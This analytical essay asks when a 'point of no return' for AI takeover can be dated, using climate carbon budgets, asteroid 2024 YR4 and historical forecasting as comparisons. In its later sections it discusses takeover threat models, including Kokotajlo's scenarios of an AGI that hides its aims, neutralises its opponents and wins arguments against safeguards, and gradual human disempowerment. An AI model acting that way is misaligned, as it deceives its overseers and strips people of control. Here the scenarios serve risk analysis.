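In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow studied how well experts on world politics can date a point of no return once the outcome is known. One example was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, then settled the dispute peacefully. The experts started on 29 October, when the peaceful ending was certain, and worked back day by day to 16 October, estimating how likely a peaceful ending had been on each day. They also estimated how likely a more violent ending had been.

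Tetlock and Lebow then split the violent endings by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, whether it killed fewer than 100 people, and whether it remained conventional or became nuclear. The probabilities that experts gave to these endings added up to more than the probability they gave to a violent ending in general. With the probability of peace included, the total was well over 100%, when it should have been exactly 100%.

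This effect can change when an outcome seems to have become inevitable. Suppose a historian says that peace became inevitable once the chance of war fell below 5%, and she puts that chance at 4% for 27 October 1962. A colleague then asks her about six kinds of war separately. She gives each a 2% chance, for a total of 12%, and decides that peace became inevitable only later, though she has learned nothing new about the events.

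Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics, and who liked settled explanations, were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly gone another way. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably deter war may say that war was never close, and will conclude that peace became inevitable very early.

People who look back on a disaster may place the point of no return too early if they think only about what happened, or too late if they imagine many alternatives in detail. They can remove this inconsistency by describing the actual outcome and the alternatives in equal detail and making sure that the probabilities add up to 100%, but the resulting date could still be wrong.

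The experts' estimates, like Sienicki and Sienicki's Q, reflect what people would probably do rather than what they could do. On 28 October, either Kennedy or Khrushchev could still have started a war.

Hindsight also makes it easy to confuse the two senses of "avoidable". American officials in 1962 didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. A historian who knows this can say which choices would have led to disaster, but she can't assume that the officials could have worked it out. Similarly, an investigator might find a warning that engineers missed before they lost control of an AI system. The warning shows that the loss was avoidable in fact. To show that the engineers could have avoided it given what they knew, the investigator has to find out how many similar warnings they received that were false alarms.

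### Knowledge grows while power falls

Comments under Kokotajlo's post describe both a drawback and a benefit of waiting. A planner can steer away from catastrophe a little today and will be able to do less tomorrow, but by then will know more about the events they are trying to shape, which they can't yet see.

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. In one of his examples, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict social effects such as air pollution. By the time those effects were clear, industries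 and cities depended on cars.

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't imply that it is always too early or too late to control a technology. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* includes an argument that it isn't really a dilemma, and Collingridge's own wording is consistent with that. He thought controlling a technology was often impossible, but he described late control as "costly and slow", and such control can still work.

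The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it real but less severe than Collingridge suggested. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Engineers understood how pollutants spread through the air even when the machines that emitted them were new, so regulators knew what to limit. They usually acted late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they caught up. The article counts this as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Late regulation could still work because it came before a point of no return.

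Nuclear power and aviation succeeded instead because control was easier than usual, which made up for the lack of knowledge. Their worst accidents are rare and hard to predict, but the danger is concentrated in relatively few facilities or standardised machines, which competent organisations run with several layers of protection.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, risks are harder to manage when they arise in a new way, when they depend heavily on how people and governments respond, or when a technology has broad and poorly defined capabilities. The risk of an AI takeover meets all three conditions. For now, AI's need for huge numbers of chips makes control easier.

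Better evidence doesn't always persuade people to act. The article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much people can take. Political pressure leads officials to interpret this uncertainty optimistically, so fishing continues until people have taken too much. An AI regulator who waits for clearer evidence could face the same pressure whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

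### Why the best moment may not be the earliest

Imagine a government with two possible remedies for a danger from AI. Only one can work, and the government can apply only one. If it chooses today, it has a 50% chance of picking the right one. Each year of research adds ten percentage points to that chance, until the government is certain after five years. But dangerous systems are spreading, and each year takes ten points off the chance that the right remedy will still work. The government's chance of success is the product of these two chances.

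| Year of the choice | Chance of picking the right remedy | Chance that the right remedy still works | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 9.5 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The best time to act is two and a half years from now. With a threshold of 5%, the point of no return is year 9.5, but a government that treated that as its deadline and acted in year 9 would have only a 10% chance of success. A planner therefore can't work out when to act from the point of no return alone, even if it is correct.

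Waiting makes sense here only because the government learns quickly enough. If the right remedy lost 20 or more points a year, the government should guess today. It should also act today if it would learn nothing by waiting, or if it had a remedy that worked equally well in both cases.

The government may be able to act early and still wait to choose a remedy. Suppose it can halt the spread of dangerous systems for the first two years while research continues. The right remedy then loses none of its effect during the halt, and the government can choose in year 3.5 with a 72% chance of success. The best first step is the halt, which leaves more time to learn, and the best time to choose a remedy is later than it would be without the halt.

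The halt helps only if the government can keep learning during it. Collingridge worried that people discover what a technology does by using it widely. If wide use is also the only way to find out which remedy will work, the halt stops that learning too, and the government still has a 56% chance two years later.

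## A single date or a gradual decline

In the example of the government with two remedies, year 9.5 is just when the shrinking chance of success reaches the chosen threshold of 5%. The critic who compared AI to a falling ball thinks that influence over the future also shrinks this way, but in far more steps. In the thread under *The date of AI Takeover*, the critic argues that influence is so complicated that there probably isn't any usefully identifiable point of no return. If someone could identify one event where everything went wrong, that would be a surprising fact about the world that would need explaining.

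The critic adds that anyone pessimistic about making AI safe should think that most of the loss has already happened. On this view, some of it happened when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines pursuing the wrong purpose but didn't drop everything to work on the problem. Some happened in the nineteenth century, because no one person combined the ideas of Charles Babbage, who designed a computer, and Samuel Butler, who wrote that machines might come to dominate people. Some happened even earlier, because the ancient Greeks didn't discover natural selection.

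The older examples are weaker than they seem. The Greeks lost no opportunity they could have used, because nobody at the time had any reason to connect natural selection with dangerous machines. At most, some action could have prevented the loss, but no planner of the time could have known to take it. The launch of OpenAI in 2015 is a better example, because some people were already trying to reduce the risk from AI by then.

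The critic's view that influence disappears in many small steps explains why a point of no return, unlike a takeover, has no exact date. Even future historians who had simulated our past a billion billion times could only summarize how much each decision mattered. In the terms of the formal definition, that summary would be a curve showing the chance of avoidance at every moment, with a separate curve for each planner and intervention set. To get a single date, someone has to pick one curve and choose a threshold.

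### The replies

Kokotajlo's post allows for a gradual loss of control over several years, and even one that began years ago and is still going on. The critic had seen that passage but thought it read like an afterthought. In the critic's view, control is actually lost gradually, and any date can only approximate that.

In response to the claim that most of the loss is already in the past, Kokotajlo said he had meant his definition to rule this out. He measures loss from the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when what little they have left "mostly dries up". This sets the baseline but leaves open how suddenly the remaining influence will disappear, so the critic's main objection still stands.

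Another commenter agreed that a literal point in time doesn't make sense, but defended the single date as a simplified model that distinguishes losing the ability to prevent an event from the event itself. The model can stop people from planning as if they had until the takeover to act, even if nobody can say exactly when their influence will be gone.

This is a good defence of the post's practical advice, but the simplified model can lead someone who knows only the date to wrongly treat all the time before it as equally good.

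### A slow decline and a steep one

Suppose the chance of avoiding a loss of human control falls by two percentage points a year, from 40% to zero over 20 years. It has fallen by half, to 20%, at year 10 and by nine tenths, to 4%, at year 18. Two people who disagree only about which of these counts as "too late" will give dates eight years apart.

Now suppose the chance stays at 40% for nine years and then falls steadily to 2% during the tenth. It drops below 20% about six months into that year and below 4% about five months later, so the same two people will name the same year.

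In general, the gap between two people's dates is the difference between their thresholds divided by the rate of decline. The thresholds are 16 points apart in both cases, so the dates differ by eight years when the decline is two points a year but by only five months when it is 38 points a year. People can reasonably choose different thresholds, as they do with the tolerated risk in climate policy. A date is informative when the decline is so steep that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

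The shape of the decline also matters for choosing between plans. Suppose one plan takes effect in year 2 and another in year 8. In the slow decline, the chance of avoidance is 36% in year 2 and 24% in year 8, so the delay reduces it by a third. Someone who knew only that the point of no return was year 18 would think both plans were early enough. In the steep decline, the chance is still 40% when each plan takes effect, so a planner can judge the timing from the date of the point of no return alone.

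### Measuring from the present

Kokotajlo's choice of baseline has a drawback if the planner keeps updating it. The table shows the slow decline when a planner repeats the assessment in later years, each time measuring the loss relative to the chance that remains at that point.

| Year of asking | Chance of avoidance | Half of that gone by | Nine tenths of that gone by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Year 10 | Year 18 |
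| 10 | 20% | Year 15 | Year 19 |
| 15 | 10% | Year 17.5 | Year 19.5 |
| 18 | 4% | Year 19 | Year 19.8 |

Suppose a planner defines the point of no return as the loss of half the current chance, and at first expects it in year 10. If the planner resets the baseline in year 10, the expected date moves to year 15, and another reset in year 15 moves it to year 17.5. As long as any chance remains, the date stays in the future and the planner never has to admit that it is too late. The problem is less serious if the threshold is the loss of nine tenths of the chance, because the first reset then moves the date by only one year.

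Measuring from the present is still sensible for someone deciding what to do next, because they can't use influence they lost ten years ago. It works badly for judging whether earlier decisions were mistakes, or for deciding when to stop trying to prevent the outcome and start preparing for it. For those purposes, the planner needs a fixed threshold, such as 4%, which this decline reaches in year 18 whichever year the planner measures from.

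### Many deadlines or one

How steeply the remaining chance declines depends on how many separate interventions contribute to it. Suppose governments have ten independent ways of preventing a takeover, each with a 5% chance of working. If they can try all ten, they have about a 40% chance of success. Every two years, one of the ten stops being usable. Each has a sharp deadline, but the combined chance falls in small steps, to about 23% after ten years and 5% after eighteen. This is roughly the straight line from before, and the critic is right that no single moment stands out in this case.

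Suppose instead that all ten rely on inspectors being able to find large training sites, and that inspectors lose this ability in year 10. The chance then falls from 40% to zero at once, even if nothing else changes suddenly. In the earlier example of a halt, the number of chips needed for training fell smoothly until the sites became too small to find.

So the explanation that the critic asked for exists in some cases. There will be an identifiable point of no return if most of the chance depends on one intervention, or on one condition that many interventions share. Anyone who claims that AI has such a point should be able to name the intervention or condition.

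### How a slow loss could become permanent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the main case for a gradual loss of control. In its scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because AI does the work better or more cheaply, and those who hold back lose out to those who don't. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, even if no AI system seizes power or seeks it.

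Their argument begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice help, but Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on people matters more. Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and for over a century about 60% of the country's output has gone to paying for labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. States that can live on oil revenues instead of taxes tend to depend less on their citizens and become less responsive to them.

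Governments and ideologies have done terrible things, but their dependence on people has limited the harm, because they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the police, a strike would stop nothing, and there would be no human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. People would have lost the bargaining power they needed to win back their position, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become effectively irreversible.

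They also argue that an attempt to repair one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem that people have no wages, but they now depend on the government for money, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they have little to threaten it with.

People might not notice the danger in time because they could be getting richer. In a simplified model of automation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A government that watched wages for signs of trouble would see them rise during the early years, when it could still intervene most effectively.

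In the terms of the ten remedies, human influence seems to have many separate deadlines, because people can vote, strike, boycott, refuse orders and revolt. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, all of these ultimately work because somebody needs human cooperation. Human influence could therefore fall fairly steeply at the end of a gradual process, if AI replaced workers, taxpayers and soldiers at about the same time. If it replaced soldiers 20 years after office workers, people would keep some of their leverage for much longer.

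Kulveit and colleagues don't say when the point of no return would be. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. They believe people can still intervene today, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They argue from incentives and historical comparisons, and don't estimate how fast the chance of preventing disempowerment is falling.

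That chance needn't fall at the same speed as human influence. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 about humanity losing its potential or core values through slow evolutionary development. He thought near-term choices might determine whether humanity goes down a track that leads there inevitably. In that case, people's influence could decline over a century, even though the last chance to prevent it had passed in the first decade.

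They also quote a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI and dies out as a result. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. So Critch expects a gradual process but still dates it to within a decade.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance have repeatedly changed how people used new technologies. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

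How people interpret AI could matter as much as what it does. A bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. The course of events might then branch, reverse or change abruptly, so a gradual decline in human control would be a poor forecast.

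The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people might not, for the reasons above, but they don't show that opposition would probably fail. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it would be strong enough. Some of the social mechanisms he lists, such as attachment to AI systems and lock-in, could also make the process harder to reverse.

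Opposition grows as people feel the harm, but their leverage shrinks as AI replaces them. If wages collapsed while hospitals, ports and power stations still needed human workers, a general strike could force a government to act, but the same strike five years later might achieve nothing. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if the harm becomes obvious early. The simplified model, in which wages rise at first, is a reason to worry that it won't.

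### What would make the fall steep

Rapid technical progress could make every plan with a long lead time useless at about the same time. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* describes how AI that accelerates research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, bringing hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. If that took five years, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would have to account for 40 years' worth of progress by the time it was ready.

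Slow adoption would work against this. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will take less than three years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. On those estimates, AI might well replace office workers gradually even after it became capable of doing most of their jobs. But slow adoption would only slow a loss of control that depends on AI spreading through the economy, which isn't necessary in Kokotajlo's example of a boxed AGI.

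A slow decline can also end in a sudden collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Suppose society is already so fragile that the next major shock will be fatal, the chance of such a shock is 10% each year, and rebuilding resilience takes four years. A government that starts today has about a 66% chance of finishing before a shock arrives, but if a shock comes first, that chance drops to zero the same day.

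The decline is almost as steep as possible, yet no forecaster could have told the government when it would happen. The government can know only that each year of waiting reduces its chance of finishing in time by a tenth, to 59% after one year and 53% after two.

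## Dates worked out in practice: carbon emissions and an asteroid

Climate scientists have calculated points of no return from explicit models, so we can change one input at a time and see how far the date moves. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated the last year in which governments could start cutting carbon dioxide emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming in 2100 below 2 °C, relative to the 1861–1880 average. If the share of renewable energy rises by two percentage points a year once the cuts begin, that year is 2035.

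Their model calculates temperatures from emissions in three steps: how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air after oceans and land absorb the rest, how much extra heat it traps, and how quickly the surface warms. They fitted the temperature step to dozens of simulations from large climate models and added random terms to reproduce their spread. Each run of the model is one possible future, so if 67 out of 100 runs stay below 2 K of warming in 2100, the chance of success is 67%. By default, emissions grow by 1% a year. From the chosen starting year, the renewable share rises steadily from 14%, and producers capture a growing share of the remaining emissions, until emissions reach zero.

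The first row of the table gives the dates for the basic case, which has no removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Each of the other rows changes one input.

| Input changed | Last year to start, 2 K | Last year to start, 1.5 K |
|---|---|---|
| None (two points a year, 67% chance) | 2035 | 2018 |
| Renewable share rises five points a year | 2045 | 2027 |
| All emissions stop at once | 2051 | 2034 |
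| Large-scale removal of carbon dioxide | 2042 | 2026 |
| 50% chance of success is enough | 2040 | 2022 |
| 90% chance required | 2026 | Already too late in 2015 |
| 95% chance required | 2022 | Already too late in 2015 |

Even two percentage points a year is ambitious. The renewable share rose only from 13.55% to 14% between 2005 and 2015, so a government that starts in 2035 must make it grow more than 40 times as fast.

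Aengenheyster and colleagues describe stopping all emissions at once as the most extreme policy that is physically possible, and use it as an upper limit on the date. That limit applies only to plans that reduce emissions. In their results, it moves from 2051 to 2058 if people also remove carbon dioxide from the air.

With the two-point policy, the chance of staying below 2 K declines gradually as the start is delayed, from 95% for a start in 2022 to 90% in 2026, 67% in 2035 and 47% in 2040. It falls by just over one percentage point a year at first and by about four a year at the end.

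Small changes in how the outcome is defined also shift the dates. If scientists measured warming from the eighteenth century, today's warming would be 0.13 K higher, and the last year to start for an even chance of meeting the 1.5 K target would move from 2022 to 2016. The calculation considers only the temperature in 2100, so a world that passed 2 K in 2070 and cooled back below it by 2100 would count as a success. Ruling out such temporary overshoots would make the dates earlier.

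Changing the model's most influential parameter by 10% or less moves one of the 2 K dates by up to eight years, so the authors are slightly generous in calling their dates robust to within a few years.

### An earlier deadline from a different policy

Stocker (2013), in *The closing door of climate targets*, started from the finding that peak warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon people have emitted. He assumed emissions would fall by a fixed percentage every year once cuts began. According to Aengenheyster and colleagues, he found that with cuts of 5% a year, it was already too late to limit warming to 1.5 K, and it would be too late to limit it to 2 K after 2017.

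Aengenheyster and colleagues' date of 2045 is also for a policy of "5% a year", but the two policies are very different. Under Stocker's, each year's cut is 5% of what remains, so about 42% of the original emissions are left after 17 years. Under theirs, the renewable share rises by five percentage points a year, so emissions reach zero in about 17 years. Stocker's model is also deterministic, giving one temperature for each course of emissions and no probabilities, but this explains little of the difference between the dates. When Aengenheyster and colleagues remove the random terms from their own model, 2045 becomes 2048, which is further from Stocker's date.

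The year 2017 may be a misprint for 2027. According to Skeptical Science's *Forks in the Road*, Stocker's chart shows that cuts of 2.5% a year from 2013 would limit peak warming to 2 °C. Emissions that shrink by 2.5% a year add up to 40 times the first year's emissions, compared with 20 times if they shrink by 5% a year. Governments willing to cut by 5% a year could therefore have waited until some time between 2025 and 2028 and still emitted the same total, if emissions grew by 1 or 2% a year in the meantime.

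Stocker's *Implications of Climate Science for Negotiators* later described the same problem without a deadline. If governments stay equally ambitious about cutting emissions but keep putting off the start, the lowest temperature target they can meet rises by about 0.4 °C every decade. They can use this rate to judge the effect of delay whichever target they prefer.

### What is left of the budgets

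Several of the dates from 2018 have passed. As of October 2026, it is too late, according to this model, to start the two-point policy and have a 67% chance of meeting the 1.5 K target. With large-scale removal of carbon dioxide, the last year to start is 2026. The deadline for starting the five-point policy is 2027. For the 2 K target, the date for a 95% chance passed in 2022, but the date for a 67% chance is 2035. These dates assume that emissions kept growing by 1% a year after 2015, so updating them would require running the model again with actual emissions.

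A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon that people can still emit while meeting a warming target with a given probability. In the 2018 calculation, the budgets from 2015 onward for a 67% chance of meeting the target are 424 billion tonnes of carbon for 2 K and 198 billion for 1.5 K. RealClimate (2017) put global emissions at 39 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 10.6 billion tonnes of carbon. At that rate, people will have used about 128 billion tonnes of the budget by the end of 2026. That would leave 28 years of emissions for 2 K and less than seven years for 1.5 K.

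Emissions cuts have to start before the budget runs out, because a budget that runs out in seven years allows a seven-year wait only if all emissions could then stop overnight. The size of the budget also depends on the choice of target and probability. RealClimate gave a budget of 150 to 1,050 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for the temperature range in the Paris Agreement, or four to 27 years of emissions at the 2017 rate.

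### Do deadlines mislead people?

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the point of no return was "in sight and hurtling toward us". The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023) argues that such language encourages fatalism, because people who believe a catastrophic threshold is near may decide that nothing they do will help. According to the essay, climate research has identified no approaching global threshold beyond which warming would escape human control. Further warming makes the damage steadily worse.

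The essay also objects that deadlines make slow measures look useless. Cutting the last, most difficult emissions in 2050 is as valuable as cutting easier ones today, but if people have "only seven years" to prevent 1.5 °C of warming, building nuclear plants or developing low-carbon aircraft seems pointless.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, criticise talk of climate thresholds more generally. They think it leads people to confuse targets governments have chosen, such as 2 °C, with properties of the climate. Some dangers may have no exact threshold. In some climate models, the system of Atlantic currents that carries heat north collapses in one run and persists in another with identical emissions.

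They also doubt that urgency alone leads to action. Floods and heatwaves are more likely to open political opportunities, because people can see them happening. In one survey experiment, people told about tipping points did not differ significantly from people told about gradual climate change in how controllable they thought climate change was. This is evidence against the idea that hearing about tipping points spurs people to act, and also against the idea that it makes them fatalistic. The Breakthrough Institute supports its claim about fatalism mainly with everyday conversations, such as friends joking about how doomed we are.

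A deadline stated with its conditions avoids most of these problems. Someone who misses 2035 with the two-point policy has another ten years to start the five-point one, so the missed date is a reason to change the plan rather than give up. Slow measures can also still help. A two-point policy that starts in 2035 takes until 2078 to bring emissions to zero, so a reactor that opens in 2050 can contribute. Aengenheyster and colleagues present their dates as a way to weigh more risk against more radical policies, which is hard to do with a slogan about the last chance to save the planet.

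The defence works only if people remember the conditions. "We have until 2035" is easier to repeat than a sentence about percentages and renewable shares, and a reader who remembers only the year has learned something close to what the critics object to.

Anyone who calls a target unachievable should also say what kind of obstacle makes it so. A commentary republished on the environmental blog Desdemona Despair disagrees with two writers who called the 2 °C limit unattainable. It estimates that the necessary changes would lower consumption growth from, say, 2% a year to 1.94%. It argues that the writers' pessimism is about politics and may be justified, but that they shouldn't present it as a physical, technical or economic limit.

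### Several launch windows for one asteroid

The Breakthrough Institute also rejects the popular picture of climate change as an asteroid that strikes suddenly after it is too late to stop. The picture fits a real asteroid better. A commenter under Kokotajlo's post used it to defend the idea of a point of no return, arguing that whether people acted soon enough for the asteroid to miss is a different question from whether it has hit. That distinction is right, but there is usually more than one answer to how soon people must act.

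Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, in December 2024. In February 2025 they put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at about 3%. Within days, further observations ruled out an Earth impact, but the chance that it would hit the Moon on the same date rose to about 4%. Debris from a lunar impact could have endangered astronauts and satellites, so *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) works out which missions could prevent one and when each would have to launch.

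One option is deflection, a slight change in the asteroid's speed that adds up to a miss over the following years. In November 2028, when the asteroid passes closest to the Sun, a change of 0.11 centimetres per second would move it by half the width of the zone that leads to an impact. Fifty days before the impact, the same shift would take a change of 155 centimetres per second. But a hard push could break the asteroid into dangerous pieces. The planners' rule of thumb is to keep the change in speed below a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed a stone would need to leave its surface for good.

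Under this rule, a single nuclear explosion would have to deliver the push by October 2029 if the asteroid had the median estimated mass. The deadline would be March 2029 if its mass were near the bottom of the estimated range and May 2030 if it were near the top, because a heavier asteroid can take a harder push without breaking up.

The other option is to break up the asteroid on purpose. The push has to be at least a hundred times as strong as the limit for deflection, so that the pieces are small and fly far apart. Such a mission can arrive much later. The planners ask only that it arrive three months before the impact, to give the debris time to spread.

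| Mission | When it would have to launch | Assessment in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow flyby to study the asteroid, arriving before 2031 | During 2028 | Possible, with about three years to build it |
| Deflection by ramming it with a spacecraft | By July 2028 | Impractical |
| Deflection by a nuclear explosion | Late October to early December 2028 | Impractical |
| Break-up by a nuclear explosion | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Possible |
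| Break-up by ramming it with a spacecraft | April 2030 to April 2032 | Possible |

Both kinds of deflection were impractical, although their launch windows were almost three years away. To ram the asteroid safely, engineers would have needed to know its mass more exactly, and there was no time to send another spacecraft to measure it first. A nuclear deflection needs a spacecraft that can travel alongside the asteroid, and building one typically takes at least five years. For a launch in late 2028, engineers would have had to start by late 2023, a year before anyone discovered the asteroid.

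An earlier paper, *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), found many launch windows and described a fast flyby as ideal for a deflection mission. Barbee and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about deflection after allowing for the time needed to build the spacecraft and the risk of accidentally breaking up the asteroid.

A window can also close gradually, as in an exercise about an imaginary asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2038. One option is to push it with ion beams from spacecraft flying beside it. For an asteroid of median size, NASA's *TTX5 Mission handout* lists three launches in 2026, four in 2028 and eleven in 2029, and the method is no longer feasible by 2033. A single nuclear device would be enough in any of those years, but people have to be willing to use it. In another imaginary case, described in *2019 PDC Mitigation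 Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019), nobody sent the nuclear devices because governments didn't settle the controversy over them in time.

### The impact that was never coming

Planners in 2025 had to decide what to do about the asteroid 2024 YR4 before they knew whether it was a threat. Telescopes on the ground wouldn't see it again until June 2028, a month before the deadline for ramming it off course. Barbee and colleagues outlined three sets of missions. Two required work to begin in late 2025, when the chance of an impact was only 4%. The third would use a nuclear explosion to break up the asteroid, and work on it could perhaps wait until the James Webb Space Telescope had tried to find the asteroid in early 2026.

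The attempt succeeded. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that observations on 18 and 26 February made the prediction more than 30 times as precise. The asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the centre of the Moon, plus or minus 800 kilometres. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) confirmed in September that it can't hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

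The asteroid was therefore always going to miss, so there was never a last moment to prevent an impact. The launch windows described what people could do if it was on course for the Moon. Someone who had heard only that deflection was impractical might have concluded in 2025 that it was too late to act, even though no action was needed.

### What this means for AI dates

Analysts could present dates for AI in the same way, with a row for each intervention that lists its lead time and chance of success. A government that was too late to negotiate an inspection treaty could then see whether it still had time to install shutdown mechanisms in data centres. It could also see which work has to start before anyone knows whether the danger is real, as with the spacecraft for 2024 YR4.

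The numbers in those rows would be much less reliable than the asteroid's. de Wit and colleagues could predict its path almost seven years ahead using gravity alone. The most important force they left out, a tiny push caused by sunlight heating the asteroid, would have added only 5% to the uncertainty. Without comparable equations for AI, experts would have to fill in the table using their own judgement, and their estimates for a single row might differ more than the rows differ from each other.

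An asteroid also doesn't change course because someone is building a spacecraft. Climate change is less simple because people react to policy, even though the atmosphere doesn't. If coal companies expected strict limits in 2035, they might sell as much coal as possible before then, and emissions would grow faster than the model assumes. With AI, both the developers and the systems could react, so announcing a deadline could make the point of no return come sooner.

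## What the choice does to forecasts of lost control

AI forecasters seldom give a date for the point of no return. They date events that are easier to define, such as a jump in economic growth, and readers have to guess how much time that leaves to prevent a takeover. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, thought of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected that it could be too late to prevent a takeover years before growth noticeably sped up.

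### Two abilities and two delays

AI can't speed up the economy until someone has built systems with the right abilities and businesses have put them to use. A point of no return also requires AI with certain abilities, and some time must then pass before the loss of control is final. Kokotajlo argues that both the abilities and the delays may differ between the two cases.

Suppose AI good enough to transform factories and offices appears in 2030, but businesses take six years to reorganise around it, so economic growth speeds up in 2036. AI that can win a political argument against safeguards appears in 2032 and wins it a year later. The point of no return is then 2033, three years before growth speeds up, even though the AI that won the argument appeared two years after the AI that could transform the economy.

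In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, businesses are slow to adopt robots and self-driving cars, while an AGI that hides its aims needs little time to neutralise its opponents. Many people are already alarmed about AI, and there have been smaller failures to learn from, but the point of no return still passes before economic growth changes. By the time growth rises, AI research has advanced so far that the rate goes from 3% a year to 300% without pausing at 30%. A government that planned to act when growth reached 10% would have no time to do so.

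A gradual rise in growth can also mislead forecasters. In Kokotajlo's scenario of an expensive AGI, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres to build a system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AGI soon wins the argument over safeguards, but its cost limits its use, so world output doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed this pattern as a rough test for a slow takeoff. Someone relying on this test would think people had years to adapt, even though they had lost their chance before growth began to rise.

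According to Kokotajlo, uncertainty favours his view that the point of no return comes before growth speeds up, because two events with different causes and delays are unlikely to coincide. This is a good reason to expect a gap between them, but it doesn't show which comes first. The more scenarios he lists, the more likely it is that at least one of them happens, but a critic could list just as many in which growth speeds up first. He admits that his arguments aren't conclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up.

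He also answers the objection that AI has far more ways to be useful than to end human control. He thinks AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks to raise growth noticeably, and that by then it could probably do everything required for at least one route to a point of no return. The 30% is a guess, and his reply depends heavily on it.

Other people's comments support both sides. Matthew Barnett pointed to economic research showing that inventions such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first because businesses have to make costly changes. Slow growth is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't yet powerful. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products and can profit from each version before a much better one exists.

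Their disagreement also depends on which interventions are counted. If only those that today's political will allows are counted, it may be too late to keep control of AI well before economic growth changes. If governments could find the will to shut down every large data centre in an emergency, it might not be too late even when the economy is doubling every year. Two people could therefore agree on every future growth figure and still disagree about whether the point of no return comes before the change in growth.

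### European expansion by 1700

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't accelerate much until about 1850. Kokotajlo concludes that the point of no return had passed by 1700, because people outside Europe could then do little about whose culture and values would dominate. He also makes the weaker claim that changing this would at least have been a lot harder in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500.

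He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. It isn't clear what in the history of colonialism corresponds to an AI that doesn't share its makers' goals. And the internet might correspond to the sailing ships and AI to the steam engine, in which case the conquest is already under way.

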